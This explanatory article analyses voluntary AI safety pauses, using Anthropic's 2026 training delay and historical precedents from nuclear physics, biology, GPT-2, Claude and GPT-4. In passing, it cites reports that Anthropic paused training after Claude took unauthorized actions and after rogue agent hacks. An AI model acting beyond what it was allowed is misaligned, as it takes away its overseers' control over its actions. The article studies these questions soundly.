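# Voluntary safety pauses by AI developers: precedents, incentives and how to tell them from delays forced by other limits

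## What counts as a voluntary pause made for safety?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to the IANS report *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company wanted more time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. The public had not known about the November date and could not check the reasons.

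Only a few companies build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Sometimes one of them delays training, restricts its own staff's use of a model or keeps a finished model from customers, and gives safety as the reason. But a shortage of chips, a disappointing model or a government order can cause the same delay. In the strict sense, a pause is a stop to a defined activity that could otherwise have continued. Calling it a voluntary pause made for safety adds the claims that the company had a choice and that worry about harm was the deciding reason.

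A commentator at techtrenches.dev argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody else can audit the plan or the delay because Anthropic is the only source for both. That may be slightly too strong. The same commentator says that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and its staff could have seen a training schedule. People in the field use the term "embedded evaluator" for an outsider who assesses a developer from inside, with access close to an employee's. The extent of that access is disputed, and the blogger thezvi judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised.

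### Where a developer can stop

A model passes through several stages before customers see it, and a company that has "paused" may have stopped at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of development, a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* that this can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. (The chips and the running time on them are called compute.) If the developer never starts the run, the more capable model does not exist, so nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it. No other kind of pause prevents as much. But a pretraining pause doesn't restrict existing models. The developer can keep improving and selling the last model it pretrained, and can test ideas for the next run at small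 scale. IANS noted that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. A reader commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use the chips for later stages, as it would have done anyway.

Those later stages are largely reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for completing them well. During RL, the model acts inside practice environments, often using software tools. Halting RL keeps an existing model from becoming more skilled and removes the danger that it does damage during training, but it doesn't affect versions the developer has already saved. Such halts also vary in scope. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of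 unreleased models for several weeks, while NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions a pause in "higher-risk" RL environments, a narrower halt that would leave the ordinary environments running.

Unlike pausing other stages of development, pausing testing can make matters worse. A test of a model's hacking skill is dangerous if the model can reach real computers. Suspending the test removes that danger, but it also leaves the developer knowing less about the model. The suspension therefore makes people safer only if the later stages, including release, wait for the tests to resume.

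Developers run trained models (inference) internally as well as for customers, and they use their own new models for code and research. Limits on internal use therefore bear on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic said it would try out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities could be used to help develop a more powerful one. Alignment work (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), security and safety research are exempt, and techtrenches.dev objects that the company itself draws the line between exempt and forbidden work. Even under a strict rule of this kind, the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and that a thief would need to run it, would remain on the company's servers.

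A release hold is a decision to keep a finished model from the public, wholly or in part. It prevents outsiders from misusing the model through the company's products. The company still uses the model internally, so the model can still speed up work on its successor, misbehave on the company's own machines, or be stolen. Many holds are partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as releasing models first to select partners, which keeps out most potential misusers but gives up some revenue.

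Press reports tend to conflate pauses in training with pauses in release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) opens by describing a pause on "release" and then reports that the company had postponed training. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some other models, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) describes as a separate step. Holding back release protects against misuse by customers, while postponing training protects against what a stronger model might do or what someone might do with its stolen weights. Evidence that a developer has done one is not evidence that it has done the other.

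### Pausing and pacing

A slowdown deliberately reduces the speed of capability development without stopping it. The companies prefer the word "pacing", which Axios calls the more anodyne term, adding that neither company is stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses it to mean that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues instead in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time for negotiating an international slowdown.

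People confuse pauses with slowdowns partly because "pause" usually refers to one activity and "slowdown" to the whole company or industry. A six-week gap before pretraining is a pause in pretraining. Whether it is also a slowdown depends on how the company used its chips and researchers during those weeks. If they were used for security work, capabilities probably advanced more slowly. If they were moved to RL on an existing model, capabilities may have advanced about as fast as before.

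### Three questions

Whether an event counts as a voluntary safety pause depends on whether anything stopped, whether the company was free to continue, and whether safety was the reason. Arguments about pauses often treat these as one question, so evidence that a training run started late is taken as evidence that safety was the reason.

Judging whether a company has really delayed something requires a plan that existed before the announcement. Otherwise, the company can announce a delay from a date it never expected to meet.

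The second is whether the company had the chips, the money, a model worth continuing with and the legal right to go on. Outsiders can sometimes check part of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, thezvi counted $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. A company with that much cash is unlikely to have delayed for some weeks because it lacked money. The commitments are much weaker evidence that it had enough chips, because a contract for future capacity does not show how many were available in November.

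The third question is about motive, and it stays open even when the first two have clear answers. A company can pause voluntarily to save money. Its staff can also be sincerely worried about safety, and say so in public, while late chip deliveries determine the actual date.

Five causes compete with safety as the explanation for a delay:

- Compute: the chips for the run have not arrived, or customers are using them.
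- Capital: the company cannot pay for the run yet.
- Weak performance: the model falls short of expectations, as The Decoder reported of models at OpenAI and Google in 2024.
- Law or government request: officials forbid the activity or lean on the company to stop, as when the White House shut down a model that Anthropic had already released, according to The Next Web.
- Commercial timing: another date suits the company better, whether because of a rival's launch or a share sale.

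The first four limit what a company can do. If one of them would have caused the delay even without a safety concern, the delay is constraint-driven. Commercial timing leaves the company free to release a model but gives it another motive to wait. It can also lead a company to release a model earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum, shortly after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown.

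Pauses made at a government's request are hard to classify. Such a pause is voluntary if the company could refuse with little consequence, but only nominally voluntary if refusing would mean losing a licence or a large contract. Most real requests probably fall somewhere between these cases.

Several frontier developers held models back in the summer of 2026. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) considered four explanations: the companies wanted to keep competitors out, wanted to curb their spending before going public, had run out of compute, or did not like what they were seeing in their newest models. He did not choose between them, and a delay alone is not enough evidence to do so.

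### The counterfactual test

A delay was safety-motivated if the developer would have started the training run on the earlier date had it had no safety concern. This test removes only the concern and assumes that the developer's chips and money, the quality of the model and the law stay the same.

Theft of model weights is both a safety and a commercial concern, because a thief could run a dangerous model without safeguards and a competitor could run it without having paid to train it. Anthropic said in its prospectus, according to NDTV, that the delay was meant to protect both model weights and intellectual property. Applying the test therefore means imagining the company without the fear of harm but still wanting to protect its trade secrets. If it would have waited just to protect those secrets, the delay fails the test, even though the security work was genuine and made the model safer.

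Suppose a developer plans to begin a training run on 1 November and begins it six weeks late. In the simplest case, the chips and funding are in place, and the developer waits because its security work needs six more weeks. The safety concern was enough to delay the run by itself, and without it the run would have started on 1 November.

Now suppose the chips arrive six weeks late, and the developer has security worries that would not have delayed the run by themselves. Without those worries, the run would still start in mid-December. The late chips alone caused the delay, so a public statement about safety, even a sincere one, does not explain it.

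In the third case, the security work needs six weeks and the chips are also six weeks late. The run would still be six weeks late if the developer had no safety concern or if its chips arrived on time. Each cause therefore fails the test, though together they plainly account for the whole delay. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

| What was enough to cause the delay | On time without the safety concern? | On time without the other limit? |
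|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | Yes | No |
| Another limit alone | No | Yes |
| Each by itself | No | No |

Here "the real reason" has no single answer. A critic who points to the late chips and a company that points to its safety standard can both be telling the truth. By the strict definition the delay is constraint-driven, since it would have happened without any safety concern, but that label leaves out half of what was going on. The right-hand column is more useful to anyone who wants to predict what the company will do next time, when the chips may be ready: a "no" there means that the company would have waited regardless. (A fourth combination is possible, in which a mild worry and a mildly disappointing model tip the decision together and neither would have done so alone. Both answers are then "yes".)

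Causes of a delay seldom last equally long, but the test still works if applied to each week instead of to the whole delay. Suppose the safety work needs *S* weeks and the other limit imposes *C* weeks, both counted from the planned date and running in parallel. The delay is then the larger of the two, max(*S*, *C*), and the safety concern by itself adds max(*S*, *C*) − *C*. If security work takes six weeks and the chips arrive four weeks late, the run slips by six weeks, and safety adds two of them. Removing either cause alone would still leave the other four. A company that called this a six-week safety delay would be attributing to safety alone four weeks that the late chips would also have caused.

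The arithmetic holds only if the two causes are independent, and they may not be. Managers who know the chips will be late may agree to a higher safety standard that they would otherwise have rejected. In that case, there would have been no higher standard and no delay if the chips had come on time, so the episode belongs in the table's second row.

### Unilateral, conditional and mandated slowdowns

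A company slows down unilaterally when it does so regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral actions".

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down only if a stated condition holds. The condition may concern the company's own models. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and if the risk is too high, withholds the model until adequate protections exist. Anthropic once went further in its framework, promising to halt scaling or deployment at certain thresholds, but it later abandoned that promise, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise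 to pause dangerous AI development*.

The condition may instead concern competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every other frontier developer verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published on techtrenches.dev, called this a pledge that "never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. That objection holds only if the forecast is right, but until the condition is met, such a promise does not stop any work and is not evidence of a pause. The two kinds are also not always easy to tell apart in practice. thezvi took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, but the company also disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed a training run.

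A mandated slowdown is imposed by law. Amodei has asked for such a law, and Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a shorter version of this wait, but it is voluntary because the company can end it at any time. The law would remove that choice, even from a company that had lobbied for the law.

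## What happened when scientists agreed to hold back their own research?

Decades before any AI company announced a pause, physicists and biologists tried to hold back their own work because they feared where it might lead. In 1939 and 1940, nuclear physicists withheld their results but kept experimenting, so their effort was closer to a release hold than to a pause. Influenza researchers stopped certain experiments in 2012, while journals published the results they already had.

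### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In January 1939, news reached New York that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared for years that such a reaction could power a bomb, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their findings to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' letters and later interviews.

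By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated about two neutrons per fission and sent papers to the *Physical Review*. Three days later Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and asked the journal to wait. The only other group doing a similar experiment was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, and on 31 March Szilard's circle cabled them a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date proved who had been first, but would delay printing until they were certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share manuscripts in the meantime.

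Joliot-Curie refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and like most of his colleagues he did not expect an atomic bomb for many years, if ever. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. And a press release had wrongly credited their discovery to a laboratory in Washington, which made it look as if the secret was already out. (Szilard had not helped his case. In February he had written to promise a cable, which then took weeks to arrive, and Fermi had written two days after him without mentioning secrecy at all.)

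The Columbia physicists gave up their hold soon afterwards, when it had lasted a few weeks. Joliot-Curie had never agreed to it, so calling him a defector is a bit unfair, but his refusal had the same effect as a defection. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. Early in 1940 Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, also asked Fermi to withhold it, and he did. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption,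 gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. The government had no part in it; when Szilard asked for help in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Just as the scheme began, it missed one notable paper, in which two Berkeley physicists reported the first step towards plutonium. They published it because they had not seen their work's connection with fission. Wartime government secrecy eventually replaced the committee.

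How much the secrecy achieved is uncertain. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, more cautiously says that the secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that the project also fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The two views are compatible, since losing one route to a reactor matters less to a project that is also short of other resources.

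Szilard seems to have had almost no selfish motive for secrecy. No legislature was threatening to regulate physics, and secrecy meant giving up publications. British colleagues had nonetheless suspected him of wanting money when he patented the chain reaction in 1934. His letters suggest otherwise, since they show that he had the patent made secret and warned the British government about bombs, but hardly anyone could have read them at the time. He also understood the sacrifice he was asking of others, and in a letter to the US government's uranium committee he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had made a name for themselves.

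### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), but the laboratory dropped the experiment. By 1974 other scientists were requesting materials for the same kind of work, and Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that he "was really shocked."

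That July Berg and ten colleagues, acting for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to splice in other animal DNA. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to devise guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next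 year.

The conference met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants replaced the original halt, which had lasted about seven months, with safety procedures. The halt ended roughly as the scientists who proposed it had said it would. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, containment was to be part of the design of every experiment, and its strength was to match the estimated risk. The NIH guidelines followed in 1976.

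Nobody seems to have broken the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. But the letter covered only experiments, and in November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique, which two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed. Boyer's efforts to commercialise the work led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Yi also describes a breach of the post-Asilomar rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene, which could be used to make a drug for sale.

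Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives from the start. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague call the moratorium a "closed shop" in which the Americans, who already had their first results, would go on exploring them while everyone else waited. If everyone observed the halt, the Americans stopped the forbidden experiments too, though any early lead in the permitted ones would still have been useful.

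It is harder to tell whether the signers also hoped to keep legislators out. They asked for rules, but from their own funder, and critics later complained that Asilomar treated risk as a technical matter for scientists and shut out other people with a stake in it. I think the best evidence of sincerity is that in 1971, three years before the public letter, Berg's laboratory gave up an experiment it wanted to do when only a few colleagues were watching.

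### Bird flu, 2012–2013

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. A board that advises the US government wanted journals to leave out key details of the work. On 20 January 2012, a group of 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

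The signers assured the public that the work had taken place in secure laboratories with proper oversight, and they wanted time to explain its benefits. They did not concede that it was dangerous. On the same day, Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they had worried about a government move to stop the research, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

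By the counterfactual test, this probably was not a safety-motivated pause. The signers said they had little fear of an accident, and even without that fear they would still have faced the public controversy and the threat of government action. They paused because of other people's safety concerns. They did stop the work, though, and while the halt lasted nobody in the group could release a newly enhanced virus by mistake.

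The 60 days turned into a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended that the pause continue until authorities had clarified the conditions for the work. The Scientist reported that Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded both studies, also favoured an extension. In October three leading signers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had now met the conditions and that waiting for every country was unreasonable. The researchers ended the pause themselves on 23 January 2013. Neither CIDRAP's coverage nor Epstein's history mentions a breach.

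The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the end of the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because there had been no independent assessment of the risks and benefits (CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of an assessment, but credited the pause with better explanations of safety precautions.

The restart also shows how an outsider can sometimes tell a chosen halt from a forced one. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the letter that ended the pause, excluded work in the United States and US-funded work elsewhere because American officials had not yet settled their conditions. Fouchier said that within weeks he would restart the part of his research that NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka's work fell under the exclusion and had to wait. From then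 on Kawaoka's delay was forced, even though he was holding back the same experiments he had voluntarily held back the week before.

In October 2014 the US government imposed its own halt after accidents at federal laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax bacteria. It stopped funding research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, except where an agency head judged the work urgently necessary. The halt did not require scientists' agreement, and several objected, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause for its own grants in December 2017, after adopting a new review process. The imposed halt lasted three times as long as the voluntary one and covered more viruses. But it applied only to research the government funded, and Epstein points out that reaching privately funded research would take new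 legislation or new regulations under existing law.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015–2019

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. The tool CRISPR–Cas9 made this kind of editing much easier, and in 2015 several groups of scientists called for a halt to using it to make babies. *Trust in Science* likens this episode to the recombinant DNA story because in both cases informal talks among peers led to a published call and then to a larger conference.

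The halt did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Like Joliot-Curie, he had never agreed to hold back, and he did not need help from anyone who had. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2019 another group of scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a fixed-term moratorium and suggested five years, during which countries could work out rules.

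Motives were mixed here too. Some of those who called for a halt to embryo editing in 2015 were developing treatments that edit cells patients cannot pass on to their children. They said openly at the time that a public outcry over embryos could hold back their own field. This gave them a commercial reason to object to embryo editing, though their objections may still have been sincere.

### What helped a halt to hold

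People who study these episodes to learn what makes a pause work usually name the same conditions: few participants, a common funder, a narrow activity, a stated end point and little money at stake. This section counts the fission attempts of 1939 and 1940 as separate cases because their outcomes were so different.

| Attempt | Who had to agree | Shared funder or gatekeeper | Stated end | Commercial stake | Outcome |
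|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups on the key experiment, a few others | None | When publication was sure to be harmless | French hopes for nuclear power | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories and journals | Breit's committee | Later publication, no date | Small | Held until wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Several groups | NIH, for American work | Better evaluation or containment | Small at first | Held about seven months |
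| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | NIH, for the two main studies | 60 days, then official review | Small | Held a year |
| Genome editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | None | No date | Some | Broken in 2018 |

Every case in the table, including the failures, involved a narrow activity, so narrowness may be necessary but clearly isn't enough. A shared funder or gatekeeper best distinguishes the successes from the failures. Breit did not have to persuade every physicist, because physicists who wanted to publish needed a journal. The United States was the largest funder of influenza research, as the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* noted, so few flu laboratories could ignore it.

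Five cases are weak evidence, though, and the ingredients tend to occur together. Circumstances also changed between 1939 and 1940, when Germany overran France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but that scientists were now "essentially on a war basis". Fear of a common enemy may have mattered more than any feature of the scheme. Ord (2022), discussing lessons from the atomic bomb, advises readers to treat its history as another traveller's account of a nearby country and not as a map.

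Frontier AI developers raise private money and have no common funder, so no official can stop their work by withholding a grant, as the US government did in 2014. Pretraining is also a broad activity. It improves a model at almost everything, including the tasks that customers pay for, whereas Berg's committee could name two kinds of experiment and leave biologists plenty of others. Developers can more easily say when a pause will end, and Anthropic gave January as the new start for its run. But a date is weaker than the condition that Berg's committee set, because it can arrive before anyone has dealt with the hazard.

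AI differs most from these precedents in the commercial cost of pausing. A flu researcher who stopped for a year lost papers and perhaps some standing, while a frontier developer has customers to keep and enormous compute contracts to pay for. The insulin race is a closer parallel to AI development than the moratorium that preceded it, and researchers broke the rules during that race.

The usual reply is that frontier AI has fewer participants than the 39 people who signed the flu letter. That is a real advantage. He Jiankui could edit embryos without help from anyone who had called for a halt, while training a frontier model takes more chips than anyone can easily acquire in secret. A small group can also negotiate more easily, as proposals for joint slowdowns assume. But the group is small only at the frontier, and companies slightly behind would have to join any halt long enough for them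 to catch up. A single refusal also matters more in a small group. In 1939 only two groups were running the decisive experiment, and Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to make the other group publish.

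## What did AI developers hold back before 2026, and for what stated reasons?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Over the next six years OpenAI and Anthropic held back several more finished models for weeks or months. The only call for developers to stop training came in a 2023 open letter, and no laboratory agreed to it.

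### GPT-2, 2019

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 and keep back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. The full model could sometimes write a coherent page from a short prompt, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

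The small version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the full size, in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI did not have this timetable at the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it adopted the term "staged release" in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the purpose was to leave time between the releases of different model sizes to analyse risks and benefits. Four research organisations studied the full model before its release. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter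 version, could change its plan to release the full model.

Research gave some support to the fear that GPT-2 could be misused. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

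The last increase in GPT-2's size seemed to add little danger. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean that the danger was never great or that the delay had worked. The first is somewhat more likely, because anyone had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version for about three months and its text was nearly as convincing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

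OpenAI held back GPT-2 even though, as it wrote in February, other researchers could reproduce its results. It said it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose to hold back their own large models. According to CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others.

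In August 2019, two recent master's graduates, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues released OpenGPT-2, their own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They had used an estimated $50,000 worth of free cloud computing and wanted to show that a rich laboratory was not needed to build such a model. OpenAI still held back the original until November. By then other groups had released even larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore served more to test staged release than to prevent misuse.

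Many AI researchers thought holding back the model was a bid for attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for AI, was among those calling it a publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had early access under an embargo while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's head of machine learning research, told Axios that the real risks were still far away. According to CSET, however, many people working on AI policy welcomed an attempt to set norms, even if this particular model was not especially dangerous.

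OpenAI gained publicity from the hold and gave up little, since it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. The hold is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than the same decision would be at a company with customers waiting. But OpenAI had written in its charter almost a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, which makes it harder to believe that the company invented the worry for the launch. A shortage of chips or money didn't prevent release either, because the model was finished and OpenAI could have posted the files at almost no cost. Without the concern about misuse, it would probably have done so in February.

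Staged release did not become the norm, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend it. The same paper describes a version that Stability AI tried in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company offered access through its own servers before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and sold access. The company said that this made misuse easier to stop and would also help pay for its research, so from then on it had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold weights.

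### The first Claude, 2022

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reported that Anthropic, several of whose founders had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei decided against releasing it and continued internal safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

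In April 2022, Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which shows that the company had a working chat model well before ChatGPT. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published shortly before Claude's launch, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic gave this account less than a year after the decision, but after ChatGPT had shown how much a chatbot could earn.

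Estimates of the delay's length come from later interviews. Amodei put it at "roughly six months" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He said Anthropic had been unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to start a race. In a 2026 podcast covered by NDTV, he again cited the fear of an arms race and said the world had "probably" gained a few months. No planned launch date from 2022 is public. Counting from late summer gives about six months, and from the spring nearly a year. The difference may only reflect which version of the model people have in mind.

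Safety concerns probably added less than six months to the wait. A company of about 50 people with a new chatbot would have needed time to build a product around it and find the chips to serve customers, whatever it thought about the risks. The fear of starting a race also cannot explain the whole wait, because ChatGPT started the race at the end of November and Claude came out more than three months later. Anthropic may have spent those months on safety tests, ordinary launch preparations, or both.

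Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks it "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Researchers at CSET have read the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that would be too expensive for a company that did not care about safety. But hardly anyone knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic thought it was giving up much less than it later appeared to have lost. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", since the race began anyway.

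### GPT-4 and the call for a halt, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. In the system card (a report on a model's risks and the tests done on it), OpenAI said that more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous behaviour. It also said it had waited partly because of the risk of speeding up a race between developers. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

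OpenAI has not published enough to show how much of the seven months was safety work, and the question may not have a precise answer. Much of the work was training the model on human feedback, which teaches it both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions, an ability customers pay for. OpenAI reported both kinds of improvement together, saying that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers on the company's own tests. OpenAI was also launching and running ChatGPT during those months.

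The hold was also incomplete. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to a limited number of people in February, was already running on the model. Some customers had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks while OpenAI prepared its own release.

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside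 experts would audit. The letter listed human cloning, changes to the human germline and research that makes viruses more dangerous as examples of technologies that society had already restrained.

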